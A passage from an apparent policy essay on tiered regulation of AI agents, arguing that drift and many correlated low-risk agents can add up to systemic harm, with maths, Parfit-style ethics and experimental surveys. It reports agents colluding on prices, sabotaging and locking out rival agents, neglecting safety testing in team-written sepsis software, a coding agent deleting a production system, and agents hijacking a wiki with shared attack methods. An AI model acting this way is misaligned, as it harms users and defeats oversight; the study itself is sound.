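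Still, this is only a partial model for agents. The stricter route applies to systems with "self-evolving" behaviour, regardless of how closely anyone supervises them, so a fixed program that runs a machine alone all night does not trigger it. A learning system triggers it only if it also performs a safety function, and the regulation does not cover most household appliances.

### Drift under an unchanged purpose

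Drift is a change in an agent's behavior, but not its stated purpose, after its provider has chosen a tier. The grocery assistant could drift far in four steps.

1. **New tools.** The provider connects the assistant to its owner's bank account so that it can check refunds.
2. **Wider permissions.** The owner gets tired of confirming orders and lets it spend €200 a week without asking.
3. **Longer tasks.** Instead of placing one order, it manages the household's food for a month, switching suppliers as prices change.
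4. **Changed behaviour.** After an update to the underlying model, it starts bargaining with the shops' own agents, which nobody had asked it to do.

After all four steps, "email and shopping" is still an accurate description, but the assistant has more autonomy, greater efficacy and more complex goals than the one its provider assessed. More generally, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that adding tools, memory or better reasoning can change an agent's profile even when the base model stays the same, as can building the agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users. They see a case for regularly reassessing agents in each deployment, though they leave open when a changed agent becomes a different one.

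The AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" for certain changes to a system after sale. Nannini and colleagues examine where expected adaptation ends and substantial modification begins, and conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift. But the Act defines substantial modification by reference to the provider's original conformity assessment, and a low-risk agent never undergoes this formal check that a system meets the high-risk requirements.

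The machinery regulation's test, by contrast, depends on danger. A change counts if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk enough to require new protective measures. A similar test for agents would catch some drift that a test based on purpose misses, but it would not cover most new tools and model updates, because the provider plans them.

Drift is not always for the worse. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, and an owner who widens an assistant's permissions may have good reason to trust it.

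### Project Vend

Anthropic's vending machine experiment is a small example of drift. In the first phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop for about a month. Willison's *Project Vend* records that the agent's instructions included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent could take notes, search the web and message customers.

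After the agent sold metal cubes at a loss and claimed it would wear a blazer, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a vending business, though it thought most of the failures had clear remedies.

In the second phase the company switched to newer models and gave the agent customer records and a view of its stock. It also added other agents, including a chief executive called Seymour Cash, and expanded to three locations, according to AllMind's *Project Vend*, a summary of Anthropic's own account. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable, but that people could still manipulate the agent and it still ran into legal difficulties. The agent's purpose in both phases was to run a shop at a profit, so a provider who classified it by purpose would have had no reason to review the classification.

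The trivial stakes are a fair reason to rate a vending agent low-risk, but the losses were small because the shop was small. Customers could talk the agent into bad deals, and that weakness didn't depend on what the shop sold. The same agent in charge of a company's purchasing could lose far more, and someone who found an argument that worked could publish it for use against every other copy.

Against this, Anthropic's employees were trying to trick the agent, which most customers don't do.

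### How closely people supervise agents

Defenders of light tiers can reply that agents mostly do small, reversible things while somebody watches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports this view. It analysed almost a million tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) made by customers' agents through the company's public interface. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73%, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

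These percentages are rough. Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none, so Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound. On the other hand, some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results before using them. The data cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, so they may not apply to the household agents that Meta and others have launched since.

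People also supervised harder tasks less, with someone involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, newcomers let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, although the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, which fits Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is separate from capability.

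Experienced users still paid attention, though. They interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, and the agent stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work, and it advises policymakers against requiring approval for every action. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells these agents. Still, the shift to monitoring is plausible for programmers, though less so for someone who bought a grocery assistant to avoid thinking about groceries.

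Anthropic also disagrees with Feng and colleagues about where autonomy comes from. Feng and colleagues treat it as the developer's design decision, which a provider could declare before sale. Anthropic says it depends on the model, the product and the user together, so tests before release cannot fully establish it. The Claude Code figures support Anthropic's view, since many users turn off the approval that the default settings require, although a provider could still declare a maximum level of autonomy.

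The AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5, while business agents often reached levels 3 to 5 once a company had deployed them. A single product can span several levels, as ChatGPT Agent did from 2 to 4, and users may not anticipate which request will lead to real actions. Four of the 30 ran autonomously with no documented way for users to stop them. For 21, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI, though the EU's disclosure duty had not yet started. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, but they did not test the agents, so a blank entry may only mean that the developer published nothing. They also included only products with at least level 2 autonomy.

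Even accurate percentages would not be enough to judge the risk, because the number of actions is so large. Meta's figures imply that roughly 2.5 million people use Muse every day. If each person's agent took 20 actions a day (an invented figure), that would make 50 million actions daily. At Anthropic's rates, 400,000 of them would be irreversible, and 13.5 million would involve no person. Nearly all of them would probably be harmless.

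*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Nannini and colleagues, in their survey of agent types, classify coding agents as subject to disclosure and cybersecurity rules but not as high-risk.

Supervision by individual users also does little to stop risk from accumulating. A person who approves a grocery order sees only one basket, so a run on rice could empty the shelves even if every order were reversible and properly approved. Approval would help more if a fault in the shared model made every assistant overspend at once, since many owners would refuse the payment. Staufer and colleagues found that some browser agents ask before making payments, but Perplexity's Comet, once started, completed tasks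 without asking.

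## How many small risks become one large risk

Premise 3 of the argument was that many low-risk systems together can cause harm that none of them would cause alone. This can happen when small harms add up, when agents share a fault, when one agent's actions provoke another's, or when people lose the ability to manage without the agents.

### Four kinds of low risk

Black and Baldwin divide low risks by whether the activity is inherently harmless or is low-risk only "net", after controls such as safety valves, bank capital or good management. They also divide them by whether the risk will probably stay low until the regulator next reviews its strategy. The agents in this table are invented examples.

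| | Likely to stay low | May change or accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently low | The activity can't cause intolerable harm. *An agent sorts one family's holiday photos.* | One instance can't cause intolerable harm, but its operations may change or many instances may add up. *An agent checks grocery prices every ten minutes.* |
| Low because of controls | The activity could cause intolerable harm, but good management prevents it. *An agent pays from its owner's account, and the bank enforces a weekly cap.* | The good management may lapse, or many instances may add up. *The owner can raise the cap at any time.* |

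If a regulator records only "low" for all four, it can't tell where to check a control and where to count instances. Black and Baldwin designed the typology for risks that are fairly simple, well understood, reversible and uncontroversial. Many agents don't fit that description well, because their behaviour can drift between reviews.

In Black and Baldwin's farm example, each milking parlour is an inherently low risk, but the risks accumulate. Suppose a river can safely dilute 40,000 litres of effluent a day, and each farm releases 10 litres. The first 4,000 farms do no lasting damage. The next one takes the river over its limit and fish start to die, though that farm releases no more than the others. A regulator that files its records by site has only 4,001 separate entries of 10 litres, while one that files them by activity can see the total approaching 40,000.

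Counting small risks costs money, however, and Black and Baldwin call it a core challenge to regulate low risks cheaply while still noticing when they accumulate. Officials they surveyed found that government pressure to reduce burdens on business made changes in risk harder to spot. Scientific uncertainty can also get in the way. According to Boyd's *De-Risking Environmental Law* (2024), the US Environmental Protection Agency has spent more than thirty years reassessing the cancer risk of dioxin, with estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. Dioxins are a single group of chemicals, and the mixtures people are exposed to are harder still to assess.

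### Four routes from small to large

Small risks can add up even when no agent makes an error or interacts with another. If ten million assistants each check one supermarket's prices every ten minutes, its website receives about 16,700 requests a second. If the site can handle only 5,000, it will stop working, even though each request was reasonable.

Small probabilities add up in the same way. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Each of a reactor's many components might then have a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe each day. With 400 reactors and 500 such components in each (invented figures), the world would run that risk a million times in five days. If the components fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is about 63%.

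A shared cause makes agents fail together. Suppose an update to the underlying model leads every assistant to ignore the words "may contain nuts". Households with nut allergies would all be in danger in the same week. Black and Baldwin give a parallel from food regulation, where meat from one contaminated source can quickly end up in thousands of products. Agents built on different models can still fail together if they rely on the same price feed or cloud provider.

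In interaction, one agent's behaviour changes what others do. Suppose each assistant buys rice early when it sees stocks falling, and each early order leads, on average, *m* other assistants to order early. If *m* is below 1, a single early order eventually produces

1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

orders in total. That is 2 orders if *m* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9, and 100 if it is 0.99. If *m* is 1 or more, the buying can continue until the shelves are empty. A test of one assistant would show only a sensible habit of buying rice before it runs out.

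Simulations of bank networks show similar jumps. *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk* describes a critical range in which adding or rewiring a few links has a disproportionate effect on the average number of defaults. Sparse networks can also be vulnerable. The paper cites one with only 3% of the possible links, in which a failure starting at any bank could reach nearly all the others.

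In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) applies the idea to AI regulation and argues that a model rated low-risk in isolation may produce high-risk outcomes inside a larger decision process. The paper is a policy brief without data. Paz also claims that no refinement of risk assessment can solve the problem. That seems too strong, because a simulation could estimate *m* for a group of shopping agents before release, and Paz recommends simulation as a tool for regulators.

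Dependence makes failures more harmful without making them more likely. Suppose assistants come to place most grocery orders, so supermarkets close their phone lines and remove most of their tills. A three-day outage that would have been a nuisance in the first year would leave some households unable to get food in the tenth. The original assessor rated an outage as minor because people could shop for themselves. In Black and Baldwin's terms, the risk was low only because of a control, but nobody had listed the tills as one. This route is slow, and shops may keep their tills because customers like them. It is also the hardest to detect by examining the product, since the assistant itself may not have changed.

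### The arithmetic of shared faults

The difference between the first two routes, adding up and failing together, is easy to calculate. Let *N* be the number of agents and *p* each agent's chance of making a harmful error on a given day. Let *r* be the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The average number of harmful errors a day is *Np*, whatever the correlation.

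The variance, which measures how widely the daily total spreads around that average, has two parts. Each agent contributes its own variance, *p*(1 − *p*), and there are *N* agents. Each agent also forms a pair with every other agent, which gives *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair contributes *rp*(1 − *p*). Adding the two parts gives

Var = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

If some pairs are more closely correlated than others, the formula still works with the average value of *r*. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

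If ten million agents each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful error on any day, the mean is 100 errors a day, and *Np*(1 − *p*) is also almost exactly 100. The last column gives one pattern of failures that would fit each row.

| Correlation *r* | Mean errors a day | Standard deviation | Possible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | About 10 | Between 70 and 130 errors on nearly every day |
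| 0.001 | 100 | About 1,000 | About 10,000 errors on one day in 100, and none on other days |
| 1 | 100 | About 31,600 | Ten million errors on one day in 100,000, and none on other days |

Even a correlation of 0.001 makes the term in square brackets about 10,000, because the formula multiplies the correlation by almost ten million. With that correlation, learning that one agent has failed today raises the chance that any given other agent has failed from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. The correlation among real agents has to be determined empirically, and researchers have begun to measure how often different models make the same mistakes.

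An assessor who tests a single agent can't tell the three rows apart, because in each case a million days of testing would produce about ten errors. Watching all ten million agents would quickly separate the first two rows, but it might not reveal the third. Its errors occur on one day in 100,000, or about once every 274 years, so the agents with the worst possible day have a 96% chance of showing no errors over a decade.

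Whether this matters depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If every error costs €100 and causes no other harm, the average cost is €10,000 a day in all three rows. But if refund desks, hospitals or couriers become overloaded, harm might grow with the square of the number of errors. Average harm would then be proportional to the variance plus the square of the mean, which is about 10,100 units for independent errors, 1 million for a correlation of 0.001, and 1 billion for a fully shared fault. The square is only an illustration, but harm also grows faster than the number of failures in many real systems, because they cope well until they reach capacity and then break down quickly.

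Correlated failures are sometimes less dangerous than independent ones. Suppose all the agents hold the same password, and any agent that makes an error leaks it. The first leak does all the damage. If errors were independent, at least one agent would almost certainly leak the password on the first day. If all the agents always failed together, the password would stay secret for 274 years on average. A critic of light tiers therefore has to show that the harm in question gets worse when failures coincide.

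### When safer parts make a less safe whole

So far, each agent's own chance of failure has stayed fixed. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) models a harder case, in which the steps that make each bank safer make the banking system less safe. A bank lowers its own chance of failure by spreading its money over several kinds of asset. But if many banks spread their money in similar ways, they become more likely to fail together, and the economic disruption tends to grow faster than the number of banks that fail at once.

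An invented example with two banks and two assets shows how this can happen. In a given year, each asset has a 9% chance of losing 40% of its value and a 1% chance of losing everything, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses 30% or more.

If two banks each hold a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and there is a 1% chance that both fail. If each bank instead splits its money equally between the two assets, a 40% loss on one asset costs it only 20%, and it survives. It fails only if at least one asset loses everything or both lose 40%, which cuts its chance of failing from 10% to 2.8%. But because the banks now hold the same assets, they always fail together, so the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 2.8%.

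An inspector who visited either bank would be right to report an improvement. The public may be better off too, since the expected number of failures falls from 0.2 to 0.056 a year. With these figures, splitting the money is worse overall only if a double failure does more than ten times as much damage as a single one, which may be true of large banks but not of small businesses.

*Risk Entanglement in the Finance-State Nexus* uses the term "fallacy of composition" for the assumption that a financial system is stable if each of its members is. Bank capital rules have had to deal with the same problem. A similar problem could arise with AI assistants if ten providers, each with its own model, all switched to the most reliable one available. Every assistant would make fewer mistakes and every assessor would approve, but any fault left in that model would affect all ten products.

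In the model by Beale and colleagues, two quantities largely explain the expected cost of multiple failures: how much risk the banks are exposed to and how diverse their holdings are. Besides setting capital requirements, regulators could therefore reward banks for diversifying in different ways from one another. The equivalent for AI would be to encourage some providers to keep a different model. If that model were less reliable, their customers would suffer more small errors in return for a lower chance that everyone's assistant fails at once. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the same comparison between joint and single failures.

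### Parfit's harmless torturers

In all these examples, somebody can eventually point to a wrong order or a failed bank. In Parfit's best-known case on this subject, there is no such failure to point to. A thousand torturers each used to have one victim, and each turned the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but after a thousand the victim was in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as badly as before, yet no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

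Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, connects this case to the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal. Besides the deaths and illnesses, many people suffered effects that were allegedly imperceptible but slightly harmful.

Almost everyone agrees that the torturers act wrongly, but it is hard to say why. Parfit offers two explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer causes a large total of suffering by adding a tiny amount to a thousand people's pain. The other is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He prefers to rely on the second because it is less controversial. The first would also condemn a lone torturer who presses the button once when the victims are already in pain from natural causes, and many people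 think he does nothing wrong.

In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky raises a problem for the appeal to groups, which is to explain why an act that makes no difference belongs to the set of acts that does the harm. Parfit proposed further principles to settle who is in the group, but later admitted that they exclude the acts he wanted to include. Nefsky also discusses the philosopher Christopher Kutz's answer, which counts people as members if they intend to do their part in a joint project. This may cover the torturers but, as Kutz recognises, it doesn't cover drivers who together pollute the air. Ten million households with grocery assistants are more like the drivers.

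Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to assess each act without appealing to the group. He argues that in many cases most acts make no difference but one triggers the harm, like the farm that takes the river over its limit. If a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25, a customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more is ordered. More generally, if *n* acts together do harm *B* and any of them might be the trigger, each has an expected harm of *B*/*n*. On this view, an act is wrong if its expected harm exceeds its share of the benefits.

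The calculation assumes that people don't know how close they are to the trigger. In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden discusses an objection from Mark Budolfson. Budolfson imagines a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. One extra purchase has almost no chance of changing how many he prints, so its expected effect is far below the average effect of a purchase. Hedden replies that spare stock moves the thresholds further apart without removing them, and that knowing about the spare stock doesn't tell a buyer where the thresholds are. But he accepts that the result depends on the evidence people have. Regulators may know both the total and the limit. If the supermarket's website could handle 50,000 requests a second and received 16,700, they could be confident that one more assistant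 would do no harm.

The torturers are harder for Kagan because there may be no trigger, only a series of steps too small to feel. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, answers the conclusion that each step is therefore permissible. He imagines a machine with levels from 0, which causes no discomfort, to 1,000, which is horrible. One lottery gives the victim a random level from 0 to 999, and another gives a random level from 1 to 1,000. If no single step up is worse for the victim, and acts that can't leave the victim worse off are permissible, then replacing the first lottery with the second is permissible, because every result rises by just one step. But both lotteries give the same chances of levels 1 to 999. The switch only replaces a one in a thousand chance of no discomfort with the same chance of the worst level, which is plainly worse for the victim. So at least one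 of the two assumptions must be false.

Spiekermann (2014) argues in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* that people act wrongly when they ignore the risk that an act nobody would notice by itself may combine with others to cause a noticeable effect. This argument applies better to a company than to a household, because the owner of one assistant has little idea what the others are doing, while a provider that sells ten million copies can hardly claim not to know how many there are.

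These replies disagree about the single act, but a regulator doesn't need to settle that dispute. The torturer controls only one button, while a regulator who puts grocery assistants in a low tier permits all ten million copies with one decision. Because that decision may make a very large difference, the regulator can't defend the rating by pointing out that each copy is harmless.

This doesn't mean that any single copy should lose its permission. In Elga's example, nothing except the victim's well-being is at stake and the torturers do no good, whereas grocery assistants save people time. On Kagan's account, an act is wrong only if its expected harm outweighs its benefit. Where the danger comes from a limit such as the website's capacity, the regulator could let every household keep its assistant and require providers to have the assistants check prices less often as the total number of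 checks approaches that limit.

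## Evidence on AI agents that share models and settings

The evidence on how small risks become large ones is uneven. Several experiments cover shared causes and interaction, one comes close to testing how small risks simply add up, and the data on dependence are mostly indirect.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Most current agents run on large language models. When two of these models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than would be expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, pairs of the 71 models tested chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average when both were wrong, compared with a third of the time by chance. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, 349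 models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since good models are likely to choose the same wrong answer when it is nearly right. Still, regulators who rely on competition between developers to keep failures independent may find it less effective as models improve.

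*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher rate in one narrow field. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared errors probably don't fully explain the vote's lower score, because voting also gives weak models as much weight as strong ones.

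These figures show which mistakes models make. The correlation *r*, which determines how far failures bunch together, depends on whether they make mistakes on the same occasions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured it on 50 forecasting questions and found a value of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model. A group of *N* equally correlated agents is worth

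*N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

independent ones, so ten agents were worth about 1.4. By the same formula, ten million would be worth about 1.5. The ten agents together got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than the 70.2% that one agent managed alone.

With ten million assistants, a correlation of 0.001 would be enough to concentrate the errors on a few bad days. The forecasters' correlation of 0.68 is 680 times as high, but they all answered the same questions, some of which were hard for every agent, while household assistants mostly deal with different baskets. Even so, if only one pair of assistants in 680 were as closely correlated as the forecasters and the rest were independent, the average correlation would be 0.001. This extrapolation is shaky because the forecasters were wrong about a third of the time, and much rarer errors may be less correlated.

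*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from different developers (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) on 568 questions. These correlations aren't comparable with the 0.68 figure, because error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have a correlation of 1. Some of the answers had probably also leaked into the models' training data.

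Shared errors leave people worse off in some settings but not others. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates. In a second simulation, each employer hired one person and applicants could choose between offers. When all employers used the same model, applicants got jobs they liked better on average, because those who received offers received several. Employers did best with the newest models, whose accuracy made up for their similarity.

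Recruitment is already high-risk under the AI Act, so moving it up a tier would not solve the first problem. An assessor who examines one employer's tool can't see which applicants all 20 employers rejected.

### The few models behind most agents

Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents in their index ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Apart from the companies that make those models, only Chinese developers used their own models. Nine of the products let customers choose between providers. The index counts products, not users or tasks, so it can't show how much of the world's agent work each model does.

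Staufer and colleagues see shared models as potential single points of failure, since an outage, a price rise or a loss of safety in one model could affect many products. They also see an advantage, because evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. Counting model families may overstate variety, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which recommends measuring how similarly models behave. The software around a model also matters. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners, concludes that practitioners make agents reliable mainly through the design of the whole system. Two assistants on the same model but with different spending limits won't necessarily fail in the same way.

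These studies examine what the agents depend on, but none measures whether people could manage without them. Measuring that would require following households and shops for years and recording, for instance, how many supermarkets still take orders by phone.

### Fifty commuters and one warning

Similar agents can crowd together without communicating. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 agents chose each day between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes.

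The experimenters then added a warning that many drivers were expected to see the message and switch to that road. About 96% of the agents crowded onto one road, and trips averaged 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Hardly any agents switched, and the crowding lasted for all 100 rounds of the longest runs.

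These agents ran on a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Turning reasoning on reduced the average trip to between 70 and 75 minutes. The warning also lengthened trips for Claude and Gemini models, but only by about three and five minutes respectively. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck on one road even without the warning. So neither a newer model nor more reasoning reliably fixes the problem.

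People did much better. Twelve groups of 20 volunteers averaged about 62 minutes, whether they saw the warning or plain travel times. Some regularly took the road that had been less crowded and others regularly avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If household assistants behaved like this, the people who had delegated their choices to them would be worse off.

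Varying the message among agents also shortened trips. They averaged 65 minutes when five of 20 agents received the warning and the rest received plain travel times, compared with 71 minutes when all 20 received plain times. A provider might therefore reduce crowding by giving copies of the same model different information or settings.

### Agents competing for the same things

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among agents into miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals get in one another's way; conflict, where agents' goals clash; and collusion, where agents cooperate at someone else's expense. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that produced all three.

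When agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and couldn't coordinate, they wrote programs that retried up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a problem caused simply by many agents' actions adding up, although competition between the agents made it worse.

In a test of conflict, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling them about one another. The agents sabotaged each other's work and sometimes locked each other out. With the newer Mythos 5 model, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In a test of collusion, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell identical goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they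 matched prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Competition law applies to an agreed minimum price whatever the software's risk tier, but it is harder to apply to sellers who only watch and match each other's prices.

The agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) are more like household assistants because each served a different person. *Worse Together* compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator acting for everyone, across 77 scenarios and up to five models. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when team members could message one another.

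| Shared resource | What counts as success | One coordinator | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar, with facts arriving over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

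In a fourth setting, groups shared a food order or a travel booking, and one person made a specific request, such as only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view at checkout only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 cases with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of the reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without it.

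Better instructions also removed the gap in the clinic, where Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95% across all scenarios, above the coordinator's 84%. Much of the damage therefore came from fixable design choices. In the computing task, however, larger teams did less. With four GPT-5.6 agents, 82% took some action, but with 16 only 25% did.

A single coordinator for every household would have its own drawback, since any fault in it would affect everyone at once.

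### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Even agents with a common goal can be less safe together than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked one manager agent and eight programmer agents to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could meet both requirements, so the result showed how the agents traded safety against cost.

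With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models but only one point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Tests of a single agent, or of the same team on a different task, are therefore poor guides to how a team will behave.

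Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Team members tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix harm when they found it. After the researchers controlled for testing, discovery of harm and attempted repairs, the average gap across models shrank from 24 points to four. In the recommender task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

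The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety specification for all the agents. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help.

The sepsis software would probably be classed as a high-risk medical device, while the coding agents that wrote it would probably be in a low tier. The tiers might still work as intended here, because the maker would have to test the finished device whoever wrote its software. A news recommender would be less likely to face such a test.

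### From the laboratory to the household

One reasonable objection is that these experiments are small and artificial. Ezaki and colleagues used two identical roads and told every agent to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged overthinking. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on targets that were impossible to meet. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, with different histories and underlying models. Real supermarkets can also ration rice, restock or raise prices, and the road experiment had no equivalent.

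The experiments are small partly because they are expensive. Running one model once through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* used about 3.4 billion word fragments. Larger groups might do worse, as they did with the computing budget, or people and shops might adapt, as the volunteers on the roads did. The experiments show that current models can crowd, collude and neglect shared problems, but not how many households would go without rice.

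The remedies also depend on who is in charge. A supermarket could set its checkout to block an order until the AI assistant placing it had read a notice about shortages. But nobody has the authority to appoint a safety lead for assistants from ten different companies. Paliskara and colleagues make a similar point about systems that arise without anyone designing them.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

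The known incidents involving agents don't fit the pattern of accumulation well. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which deleted a live system in December 2025, would probably be in a low-risk tier. But a single copy with permission to delete the system caused the outage. According to Amazon, it affected only one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region in mainland China.

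Paliskara and colleagues cite two incidents in 2026 that involved groups of agents. One occurred at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and in the other, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. The agents had a security task to solve. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how agents became more capable by using attack methods that others had posted on a message board. There is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the attack.

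Agents that a developer runs only for its own tests never reach the market, so they would probably have no risk tier. The duties that apply to their underlying models are more relevant. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to examine the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control, so premise 4, that no other rule covers the harm, is weak for these agents.

None of these three incidents involved many low-tier agents disrupting something large while each did what its provider had described. That counts against the claim that the danger has already materialised. It is weaker evidence that the danger is absent, partly because personal agents have had millions of users for only a few months. Accumulated harm may also be harder to recognise than a deleted system, because a shortage or price rise caused by shopping agents could look like an ordinary change in demand.

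### What financial authorities have said

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators internationally. In a June 2026 consultation report, it warned that reliance on a few cloud, hardware and model providers, and on shared models and data, could push institutions towards correlated behaviour, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. In a downturn, this could amplify herding, where firms copy one another or react in the same way. The FSB also "strongly" encouraged company boards to consider safeguards against AI risks, including those from agents, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

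These warnings are easy to overstate. In a letter published by the FSB (2026) on 31 August, its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that optimism about AI, together with high valuations and borrowing, could amplify a market fall. That concern is about investors rather than agents. The blogger elmerdata points out in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem* that Bailey does not call autonomous agents a systemic risk and that the danger he names from advanced AI is to cybersecurity.

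*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that autonomy creates new systemic risks, which supervisors can't manage by checking firms' conduct afterwards. It also quotes a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that raises concerns about a gap between what AI systems decide and the regulator's ability to find a responsible person. Similarly, nobody was responsible for the agent teams as a whole.

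A bank's trading agent would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act, whose high-risk list covers the credit scoring of individuals but not trading. Financial supervisors still oversee the bank, so a low risk tier doesn't mean little oversight in this case. The FSB has finalised 12 sound practices for adopting AI, which are also meant for financial institutions. They are not meant for a household assistant that moves its owner's savings to whichever account pays the most, even if ten million copies of it move money on the same day.

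## Whether accumulated harm could become catastrophic

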